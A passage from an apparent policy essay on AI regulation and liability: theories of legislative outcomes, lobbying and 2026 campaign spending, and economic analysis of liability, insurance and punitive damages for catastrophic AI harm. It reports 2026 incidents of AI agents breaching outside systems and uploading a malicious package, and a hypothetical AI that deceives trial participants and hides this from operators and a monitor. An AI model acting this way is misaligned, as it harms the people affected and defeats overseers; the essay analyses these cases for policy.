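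Legislators may also favor a bill because they trust its enforcer, as a dispute from 1887 suggests. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* recounts that both sides in Congress wanted to regulate the railroads but disagreed about who should enforce the law. The Senate backed the Cullom bill, which created a commission, because senators would confirm the commissioners and could expect to influence them. Supporters of the rival Reagan bill preferred the courts because they feared that the Senate, and through it the railroads, would control a commission. Congress chose the commission.

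In his dissertation *Rational Individual Behavior and Collective Irrationality*, Mathew McCubbins proposed that the form a law takes depends largely on the structure of the regulated industry and the preferences of interest groups. This is plausible for frontier AI, where a few companies do most of the work and disagree with one another, but it gives no simple prediction about whether legislators will rely on courts.

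### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress oversees agencies. In "police patrols", legislators go looking for problems. In "fire alarms", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then respond to the complaints. Fire alarms save legislators time and let them win credit from people with actual grievances, instead of spending months inspecting things that turn out to be fine.

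The theory is about overseeing officials, but it extends naturally to companies. An audit counts as a police patrol, while lawsuits, incident reports and whistleblower complaints count as fire alarms. If legislators prefer fire alarms, we would expect them to keep those provisions and drop audits.

California and New York roughly fit the theory that legislators would rather rely on others to report problems than set up routine checks. Both kept incident reporting and dropped audits, and California also protects whistleblowers. Illinois kept outside reporting and added routine checks. The EU has incident reporting too, but its AI Office can inspect a model without waiting for a complaint. The theory doesn't explain why none of the three state frontier laws gives injured people a new right to sue. If legislators only wanted others to do the watching, that right would have been an obvious choice,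 because victims and their lawyers have the strongest reason to raise an alarm.

### Lawsuits as enforcement without a budget

In *The Litigation State* (2010), Sean Farhang argues that Congress encourages private lawsuits when it doesn't trust the president to enforce a law. One of his main examples is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work. The bill needed Republican votes in the Senate, and those Republicans did not want an agency that could issue orders to employers. The Act relied largely on private suits instead, and let workers who won recover their lawyers' fees. By Farhang's count, private parties brought 97% of about 1.65 million suits that enforced federal statutes over a decade.

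Thomas Burke, in *Lawyers, Lawsuits, and Legal Rights* (2002), adds that lawsuits let legislators act without raising taxes or building a bureaucracy. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, for example, made employers and businesses accommodate disabled people and bear much of the cost. Disabled people could enforce many of their rights by suing.

Legislators can influence how many people sue under a law by setting the damages a winner receives, which lets them strengthen enforcement without hiring anyone. Suppose a chatbot causes a user a $50,000 loss, the user has a 70% chance of winning, and a lawyer would have to spend $30,000 on the case in return for a third of any award. The lawyer can expect to receive about $11,700, so he turns the case down. If a statute guarantees $150,000 to anyone who wins, as the first version of Tennessee's chatbot bill proposed, the lawyer can expect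 $35,000 and takes the case.

This theory is the best support for the common claim, and it fits the narrow laws. The Children's Advocacy Institute recommended AB 316 to Newsom partly because it needed no government programme, and California and Oregon let individuals enforce their chatbot laws. But the theory fails on frontier safety, where legislators had the same reason to save money and still relied on officials. New York and Illinois solved the budget problem by charging large developers for the cost of supervision. In the EU, where Burke's reasons apply less, officials enforce the AI Act, but the revised Product Liability Directive relies on private suits.

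Farhang's theory will get a better test from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president whose Commerce Department would enforce most of the pending frontier bills. If Farhang is right, we should see Democrats add more private rights to sue to those bills. The SAFE AI Act and the CLAIM Act both contain liability provisions. But the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all give the department new powers, which is odd for legislators who distrust it.

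### Trial lawyers against business

Future accident victims are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to lose. In the United States they have an organised ally in trial lawyers, because the lawyers earn a share of what victims recover. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey argued in *The Role of Lawyers in Changing the Law* (1994) that these lawyers had shaped modern product liability law in their own interest. Businesses, insurers and doctors have campaigned for decades to limit liability. They have won limits on damages in many states but have had less success in Congress. In 1994 Congress passed a narrow law protecting the makers of small aircraft from most suits over planes more than 18 years old. It passed a general product liability bill in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it.

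When both sides are organised, each can usually stop the other's most ambitious bills, and what passes is narrow. AI liability in the United States fits this pattern well. AB 316 and several chatbot laws passed, but strict liability bills failed in New York and Illinois, as did the Illinois shield bill, and Congress has passed neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act. Of the theories considered here, this one most easily explains why bills that would have pushed liability in opposite directions failed.

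There is less evidence that trial lawyers caused these results. Consumer Attorneys of California supported AB 316, but the best-known critics of the Illinois shield were Anthropic and several legal scholars. The theory also doesn't fit the EU, where trial lawyers are much weaker, yet a broad strict liability directive passed and a modest directive on proof failed.

### The advantage of the status quo

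Most studies of lobbying start from famous fights, which can make lobbyists look more powerful than they are. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists had been active in Washington. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues through two Congresses between 1999 and 2002. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money to spend on lobbying or campaign contributions won only about half the time.

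Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. Rich and poor groups often shared a side, so comparing each side's total resources is a poor way to measure any one donor's influence. Existing law also reflects earlier victories by the well-off, who then only need to defend it. Defending it is easier than changing it because legislators have little time and can ignore a proposal more easily than pass it.

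The status quo spares AI developers from federal safety rules but leaves victims free to sue them for negligence, which a liability shield would have changed. Once California had enacted SB 53, federal pre-emption also meant changing the status quo. Of the cases here, Congress follows the pattern most closely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

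### Predictions against cases

"Mixed" means some important bills in a place fit the prediction and others did not. "No law" means the prediction concerns enacted laws and Congress has passed none.

| Theory | Prediction | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson | Costly rules fail and shields pass | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed |
| Wilson | Safety laws pass where a determined sponsor uses public alarm | Mixed | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
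| Stigler | Safety laws protect large developers from rivals | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No law |
| Peltzman | Laws are compromises between industry and public | Right | Right | Right | Right | No law |
| Veto points | More actors who must agree, fewer or weaker laws | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Blame-shifting | Legislators leave hard choices to an agency | Wrong | Mixed | Wrong | Right | No law |
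| Fire alarms | Laws rely on reports and complaints, not inspections | Right | Right | Mixed | Mixed | No law |
| Suits without a budget | Legislators use private suits to save public money | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed | No law |
| Trial lawyers against business | Broad liability changes fail in both directions | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Status quo | Most proposals fail, whoever they help | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Right |

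### Lobbying on AI

Lobbying money is a possible explanation for these outcomes, since there has been plenty of it. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal lobbying records for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring, counting a lobbyist once for each client. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

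These figures include anyone who mentioned AI once in a year, and most of the lobbyists' corporate clients were outside the software industry. A hospital group that lobbies on AI billing tools may not care about frontier models. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. Baumgartner's results give reason to doubt the claim, since Congress leaves most issues alone even when lobbyists are less active.

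Estimates of lobbying spending vary with what they include. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) put AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. Sludge (2026) reported more than $105 million in federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies, and Issue One counted $71 million by a different list of eight. POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

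None of these totals separates liability from safety rules, so they do not show which the companies fear more. They also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators passed the American frontier laws.

### Campaign groups and the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that hide their donors. Sludge reported that Meta separately set aside $65 million for its own super PACs.

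The super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports from official filings that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

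Public First, on the other side, wants binding safety rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on election campaigns, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million that could be spent on them. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. The groups' backers include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

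Estimates of these groups' total spending on races range from $72.3 million (Gage) to $79 million (used by Sataua). By Gage's figures, groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million and groups that oppose it spent $27.9 million. Olson would not have expected advocates of a diffuse public benefit to outspend the industry, although much of the advocates' money also came from people in the industry.

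The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The nomination therefore still went to a candidate who wanted to regulate AI. Fortune (2026) concluded that across 35 elections AI companies were getting very little for their money.

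After that the industry became cautious. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost by more than four points. Leading the Future also backed the losers of close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and the winner of one in Florida. Public First's main Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener, while most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

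These records are poor evidence of the money's effect. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that most of the ten candidates those two groups targeted were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Groups can also improve their records by backing candidates who are certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future copied. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

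The elections came too late to influence any of the state laws, but the threat of campaign spending came early enough to do so. Leading the Future existed when Newsom signed SB 53, and it was spending against Bores around the time Illinois legislators passed SB 315. That bill drew five votes against, which gives no sign that the spending frightened legislators. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after November and thinks even strict liability for developers may now be possible.

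### What voters want

The public generally favours AI rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

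Commentators disagree about how much this affected the congressional results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races. The exit poll can't settle the question because it asked about AI and data centres together, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

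None of these polls offered a choice between making developers pay after harm and regulating them beforehand. General support for AI rules also can't explain why Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed another a year later. But it may explain why the shield and the moratorium were so hard to defend once people had heard of them.

### Strength, endorsement, victims and merit

A simpler explanation than any of the theories is that weak bills pass and strong ones fail, whether they address liability or safety, though this fits the US cases better than the EU ones. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026) found that only 33 of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, or 12%, regulated the companies that develop or deploy AI. In the United States, the weaker AB 316 and SB 53 passed, while the strict liability bills and SB 1047 failed. The Illinois shield also failed, even though it would have imposed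 almost nothing on developers, so the explanation works better if "strong" means a large change in who bears the cost of harm, in either direction. Even that version fails in the EU, where the AI Act and strict product liability passed but the mild liability directive did not.

Bills that developers endorse also tend to pass. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both it and OpenAI supported SB 315. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the two companies disagreed about the shield. But AB 316 passed without any known endorsement from a frontier developer. Companies may also endorse bills because the bills are weak or already likely to pass, which may explain OpenAI's late support for SB 315. The Massachusetts proposal would be a better test, because it is demanding and Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI and Google about it.

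Visible victims probably help a bill win over both parties, but a bill can pass without them. Hayden names two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose deaths led to lawsuits and helped drive chatbot legislation. Brennen found that of the 14 states with new laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, Republicans fully controlled eight and Democrats six. Frontier laws, which have no comparable victims, have passed only in Democratic states. Still, three states passed them before any catastrophe, and states also passed at least six laws in 2026 on health insurers' use of AI and 28 on data centres.

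Legislators may also have judged the bills on their merits, though interest-group theories leave little room for this. Some evidence supports it. California senators fixed a real ambiguity in AB 316, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around an expert report, and Illinois delayed its audits to give qualified auditors time to appear. Other decisions are harder to explain this way. The same expert report favoured independent evaluation, which California dropped, and several of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, which he signed. Legislators' own claims to have voted on the merits don't help settle the question, because almost all legislators make them.

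### What five chosen cases cannot show

These cases are well known because something striking happened in them, such as a veto, a withdrawal or a unanimous vote. Most AI bills die in committee with little notice. A theory that explains the well-known cases may be useless for the rest, and those cases don't show how often either kind of bill passes.

New York, Illinois and the first federal drafts all borrowed from SB 53, so the five cases are not independent tests. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the other states might have copied that bill instead, and several entries in the table would then be different.

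If a theory had an even chance of being right in each of the five places, it would be right in at least four about 19% of the time, so about two of the ten theories should do that well by luck. In the table, three do: Peltzman's, veto points, and trial lawyers against business. Many entries are also debatable. For example, anyone who thinks Hochul's amendments turned the RAISE Act into a different law could mark Wilson's theory wrong on New York.

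A better test would follow Baumgartner's method. Researchers would draw AI bills at random, score how much each would cost developers before learning what happened to it, and record who endorsed it and when. They could then compare liability bills with safety bills of the same strength. The 2025 count includes far too few bills of either kind, so researchers would need several more years of bills.

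## What liability can do about catastrophic harm

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent that harm, and legislators don't have to tell it how. This incentive is fairly strong for accidents like corrupted hospital records. It is much weaker for catastrophes, where the developer may be unable to pay and the victims may be unable to sue.

### Shavell's four tests

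The Harvard economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies, 1984). They concern who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much the system costs to run.

Liability works best when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It works badly when a company can't pay for the harm or expects to escape a suit. Rules set in advance avoid both problems, because a company must obey them whatever its assets and whether or not anyone is hurt. But liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while officials enforcing rules have to check companies continually.

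Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, thought that existing law roughly follows these tests. If someone cuts down a tree and it falls on a neighbour's garage, the owner knew more about the tree than any official, can probably pay for a garage, and is easy for the neighbour to identify and sue, so society leaves such accidents to the courts. Society regulates other risks in advance. A nuclear accident, for example, could cost far more than the company owns, and a patient with lung cancer may never learn whether her workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it.

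The tests give mixed results for frontier AI. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and victims might be unable to trace it to a particular model. Both problems favour rules that apply before harm occurs.

### A developer that cannot pay in full

In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on care to minimise its own expected cost:

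x + p(x) × q × min(h, A)

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and A is the company's assets. A company can't pay more than it has, so the most it can pay for the harm is min(h, A), the smaller of the harm and its assets. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x) × h, the full cost of care and accidents. The company's goal matches society's only if victims are certain to sue and the company could pay for all the harm.

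Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could spend $500 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Effect of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Saves $500 million |
| To the developer, if victims are certain to sue | $200 million | $600 million | Costs $400 million |
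| To the developer, if it has a 50% chance of escaping suit | $100 million | $550 million | Costs $450 million |

The precaution costs $500 million and reduces society's expected losses by $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected damages by only $100 million, and it declines to take it. If the developer has a 50% chance of escaping a suit, the saving drops to $50 million. The developer would need $500 billion in assets for the precaution to break even, or $1 trillion with the 50% chance of escape.

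Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may spend too little on safety, and may also build the plant when it should have built something else.

Shavell also proved that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. The precaution in the example only halves a developer's expected damages under strict liability, but it eliminates them under negligence if courts regard it as reasonable care. The developer with $100 billion would still decline, because it would spend $500 million to avoid $200 million in expected damages. But a developer with $300 billion would take the precaution under negligence and not under strict liability.

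In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that limited assets are the main problem in this industry. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a judgment of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many AI startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because so much else drives them, above all the race to build more capable models.

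This is a fair point about a $20 billion judgment, but a $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets of every company Trout considered. If competition leads founders to ignore the threat of a $20 billion judgment, damages influence them even less than they do in Shavell's model.

### Harm that no lawsuit reaches

Even a developer that could pay damages might never have to, because victims may be unable to prove that its model caused the harm. If a terrorist group released a virus that it had designed with help from AI, investigators might find that the group had used three models from different companies, along with published research. Each victim would have to prove that the harm would not have happened without a particular model. If the group had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have no record of how the group used it.

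The developer could also argue that the terrorists caused the deaths. Courts sometimes reject this argument when the crime was foreseeable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and suggests treating AI developers the same way.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But he doesn't think Meta could be liable for making the whole industry less careful. In his example, Chinese developers learn from Meta's open model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. Meta's decision to release the model contributed to the harm, but the connection is too remote for a court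 to hold Meta liable.

Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, which excludes another large share of the harm. In the electricity grid example, the owner could seek $2 billion for its equipment. If the blackout also cost shops, factories and banks $30 billion in lost business, most of them could recover nothing for negligence, because the attack damaged none of their property. The developer would face claims for about a sixteenth of the total harm, even if it could afford to pay the full amount.

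Other losses are too small for each victim to pursue. If an AI agent defrauds ten million people of $40 each, the total is $400 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action, which combines many people's claims in one suit, can help if the claims are similar enough. Weil thinks tort law has no remedy for some kinds of harm, such as political disinformation and election interference.

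Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* observes that no one can sue after AI has killed or enslaved humanity. The chance of a suit, q in Shavell's formula, is then zero, so the threat of damages gives even the richest developer no reason to spend on prevention. Its owners and staff would still have a strong reason to avoid such a disaster, with or without liability law, because they would be among the victims.

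### The break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems, and the damage was small enough for courts to handle. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

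In a negligence suit, the government could try to recover what it spent investigating the breach and securing the portal, though OpenAI might argue that this was purely economic loss. If the agent had altered a medical record and a doctor had relied on it, the patient would have a claim much like the hospital patient's. Someone whose record the agent could have read, but who suffered no harm, would have no injury to prove. No one could recover damages for the three months of silence unless the delay had made the harm worse. Under a law that requires incident reports, the silence could be a violation even if it caused no harm.

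Carelessness would be easier to prove in the four cases Anthropic disclosed between July and September. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its models were told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Negligence law handles such mistakes well, and California's AB 316 would stop Anthropic from blaming the models' autonomy.

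The Hawley–Murphy bill would give victims of hacking by AI agents a clearer right to sue, but damages could still be low. In one of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anyone whose computers the package damaged might have a claim. But if a thousand programmers each lost an afternoon checking their systems, few would think a suit worthwhile.

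These incidents are alarming mostly because of the harm the agents might have caused, but compensation covers only actual harm. A developer that cared only about paying damages would have little reason to change its behaviour after a breach with minor effects.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts that hear cases about smaller accidents to also charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, which the court divides among the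 participants, so each receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

An award like this could persuade the developer with $100 billion to take its $500 million precaution. The precaution halves the risk of catastrophe, so it would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $1 billion, and the developer could pay either amount. If the developer were sure that its system would cause a smaller accident and that a suit would succeed, taking the precaution would save it $1 billion in damages.

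If the developer thought the chance of such an accident was one in ten, it would expect to save $100 million and would decline the precaution, as it did before. The precaution pays for itself only if the chance is at least one in two. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, to $20 billion, but that would bankrupt some developers and bring back the problem Weil is trying to solve.

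Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few of these warning shots, and that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. A developer could, for example, train its system never to deceive people in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive its operators about something more dangerous. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

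Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. American courts are also reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial example they are 200 times as large. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. State courts can change these rules, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to.

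Juries would also have to estimate the risk. One expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, so the award could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and must make it before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good answer where the alternative is a ban or a licence, but it is less convincing against milder rules, because an official can enforce a duty to report incidents without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

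The Medicare breach suggests another difficulty with punitive damages, which courts add only to a successful claim. If an accident leaves nobody with a loss worth suing over, no jury will consider how much worse it could have been. Some of the most informative near misses may cause no such loss.

### Strict liability

Weil expects people harmed by AI to find it extremely difficult to prove carelessness, partly because courts don't count declining to build the system as a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so they would be more likely to win.

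It would also give developers a reason to do safety research. Following every established safety practice would no longer protect them from liability, so they would gain from discovering new ones. This is a substantial advantage because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

But negligence can be a stricter standard than Weil's argument suggests. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. The court's reason was that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could likewise find a developer careless for skipping a cheap test that none of its competitors ran.

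Strict liability does not increase what a developer can pay. It may even be the worse rule for a company with too few assets to cover the harm, such as the developer with $300 billion. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that supporters of strict liability for AI businesses have overlooked the cost of insuring it, which could hurt the people the rule is meant to protect.

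### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay regular premiums for a risk that is otherwise a distant threat. If the developer in the example could buy $1 trillion of cover at a price equal to its expected losses, it would pay $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. It would therefore spend the $500 million on the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it had done so.

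Insurance can make accidents more likely if the insurer can't check how careful the policyholder is. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Its insurer can't tell how well it trains its staff, so better training doesn't lower the premium, and the policy would pay for an accident anyway. Without insurance, the company would have trained its staff to protect its own $200 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer had run a particular test, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's researchers had looked seriously for signs of deception.

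In any case, nobody sells $1 trillion of cover. Trout estimates that a single company could get no more than about $20 billion of cover, and that American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all the risks they insure. With $20 billion of insurance on top of its own $100 billion, the developer would save $120 million by taking the precaution, still far less than the precaution would cost.

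Developers' existing policies would pay much less than that. Trout is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the attack on the electricity grid.

Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI at the next round of renewals, because they consider the risks too varied and obscure to price. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in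 the United States. Their prediction is most plausible for frequent, modest losses, because insurers can learn from past claims, and they have none for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, believes insurance could still do a lot of good if legislators designed the requirement carefully. Requiring many companies to carry small policies would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion each in coverage for named catastrophic risks, and would not let them use their own subsidiaries as insurers.

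Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for roughly 6% to 10% of the amount insured. They would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers did not. The nuclear industry has insurers of both kinds.

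In the example, $2 billion of cover would increase the developer's saving from the precaution by only $2 million, so most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's actions. It could inspect developers, refuse cover to reckless ones, and pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. But Trout warns that under negligence a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's safety standards low, because courts use those standards to decide who was careless. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability.

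Compulsory insurance is close to licensing, with insurers making the decision instead of officials, because a developer that couldn't find an insurer could not legally release its model. Weil acknowledges that it is "a bit of a hybrid". If no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover what traditional insurance can't. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. They would presumably demand more interest from a developer they considered careless, which would give the developer another reason to be careful. The bonds could bring in money from well beyond the insurance industry, but somebody would still have to define the disaster precisely and establish that it had happened.

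### A shared pool like the nuclear industry's

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance and caps their liability for radiological damage at the maximum the industry's insurance can pay. If an accident is too large for one operator's policy, every operator must contribute.

Such a pool helps victims get paid quickly. But the cap weakens the incentive to prevent the accident, because capping a company's liability at $20 billion has the same effect in Shavell's formula as reducing its assets to $20 billion. The developer in the example would then save only $20 million by taking the precaution.

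Kierans and colleagues nonetheless think a cap could be useful as a reward for developers that voluntarily adopt rigorous safety documentation. The value of this kind of liability shield would depend on how demanding the documentation was. The conditions in Illinois's SB 3444 show how little such a shield can require of developers.

Weil opposes copying Price–Anderson for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so society loses little by capping operators' liability. He thinks no regulator can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

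An uncapped pool would partly meet this objection. If five developers with $100 billion each had to pay for one another's disasters, they would together have $500 billion at stake, just enough for the group to break even on the $500 million precaution. But the developer paying for the precaution would still save only $100 million of its own money, so the other four would need the power to inspect it and require the precaution, or would have to share the cost.

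### Where liability does better

Officials can require only the precautions that somebody has thought of. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has to consider dangers that no official has listed, and it can adopt a better precaution without waiting for an agency to revise its rules. Weil expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax because they understand frontier models less well than the developers do. He also thinks developers who expected to be liable would adopt the most obviously worthwhile precautions without being required to.

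Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules before a major case arises, because the expectation of damages can deter developers before the first lawsuit. So far the proposals are vague, which makes it hard for developers to plan for liability. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI accepts liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the blueprint for stating this as a single principle and never defining "severe risk".

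Evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to what they stand to lose. Trout cites research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which found that the prospect of bankruptcy made companies less careful and that compulsory insurance could make them more careful. None of this research concerns disasters as large as those that frontier safety laws address.

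Shavell concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together. In his numerical example, different companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The regulator can't tell which ones are most dangerous, so it requires every company to spend the same amount on care, $86.12. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best policy is to combine liability with a lower standard of $70, because most companies will spend more than that to avoid damages. If each company has $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing.

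Even in that second case, a company can expect to pay 30% to 50% of any harm it causes. The developer with $100 billion in assets and a 50% chance of avoiding a lawsuit can expect to pay 5% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. But the same developer could pay in full for an accident like the $2 billion attack on the grid, and fear of damages might persuade it to do more than a safety law requires.

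## What the safety laws require, and whether it prepares for catastrophe

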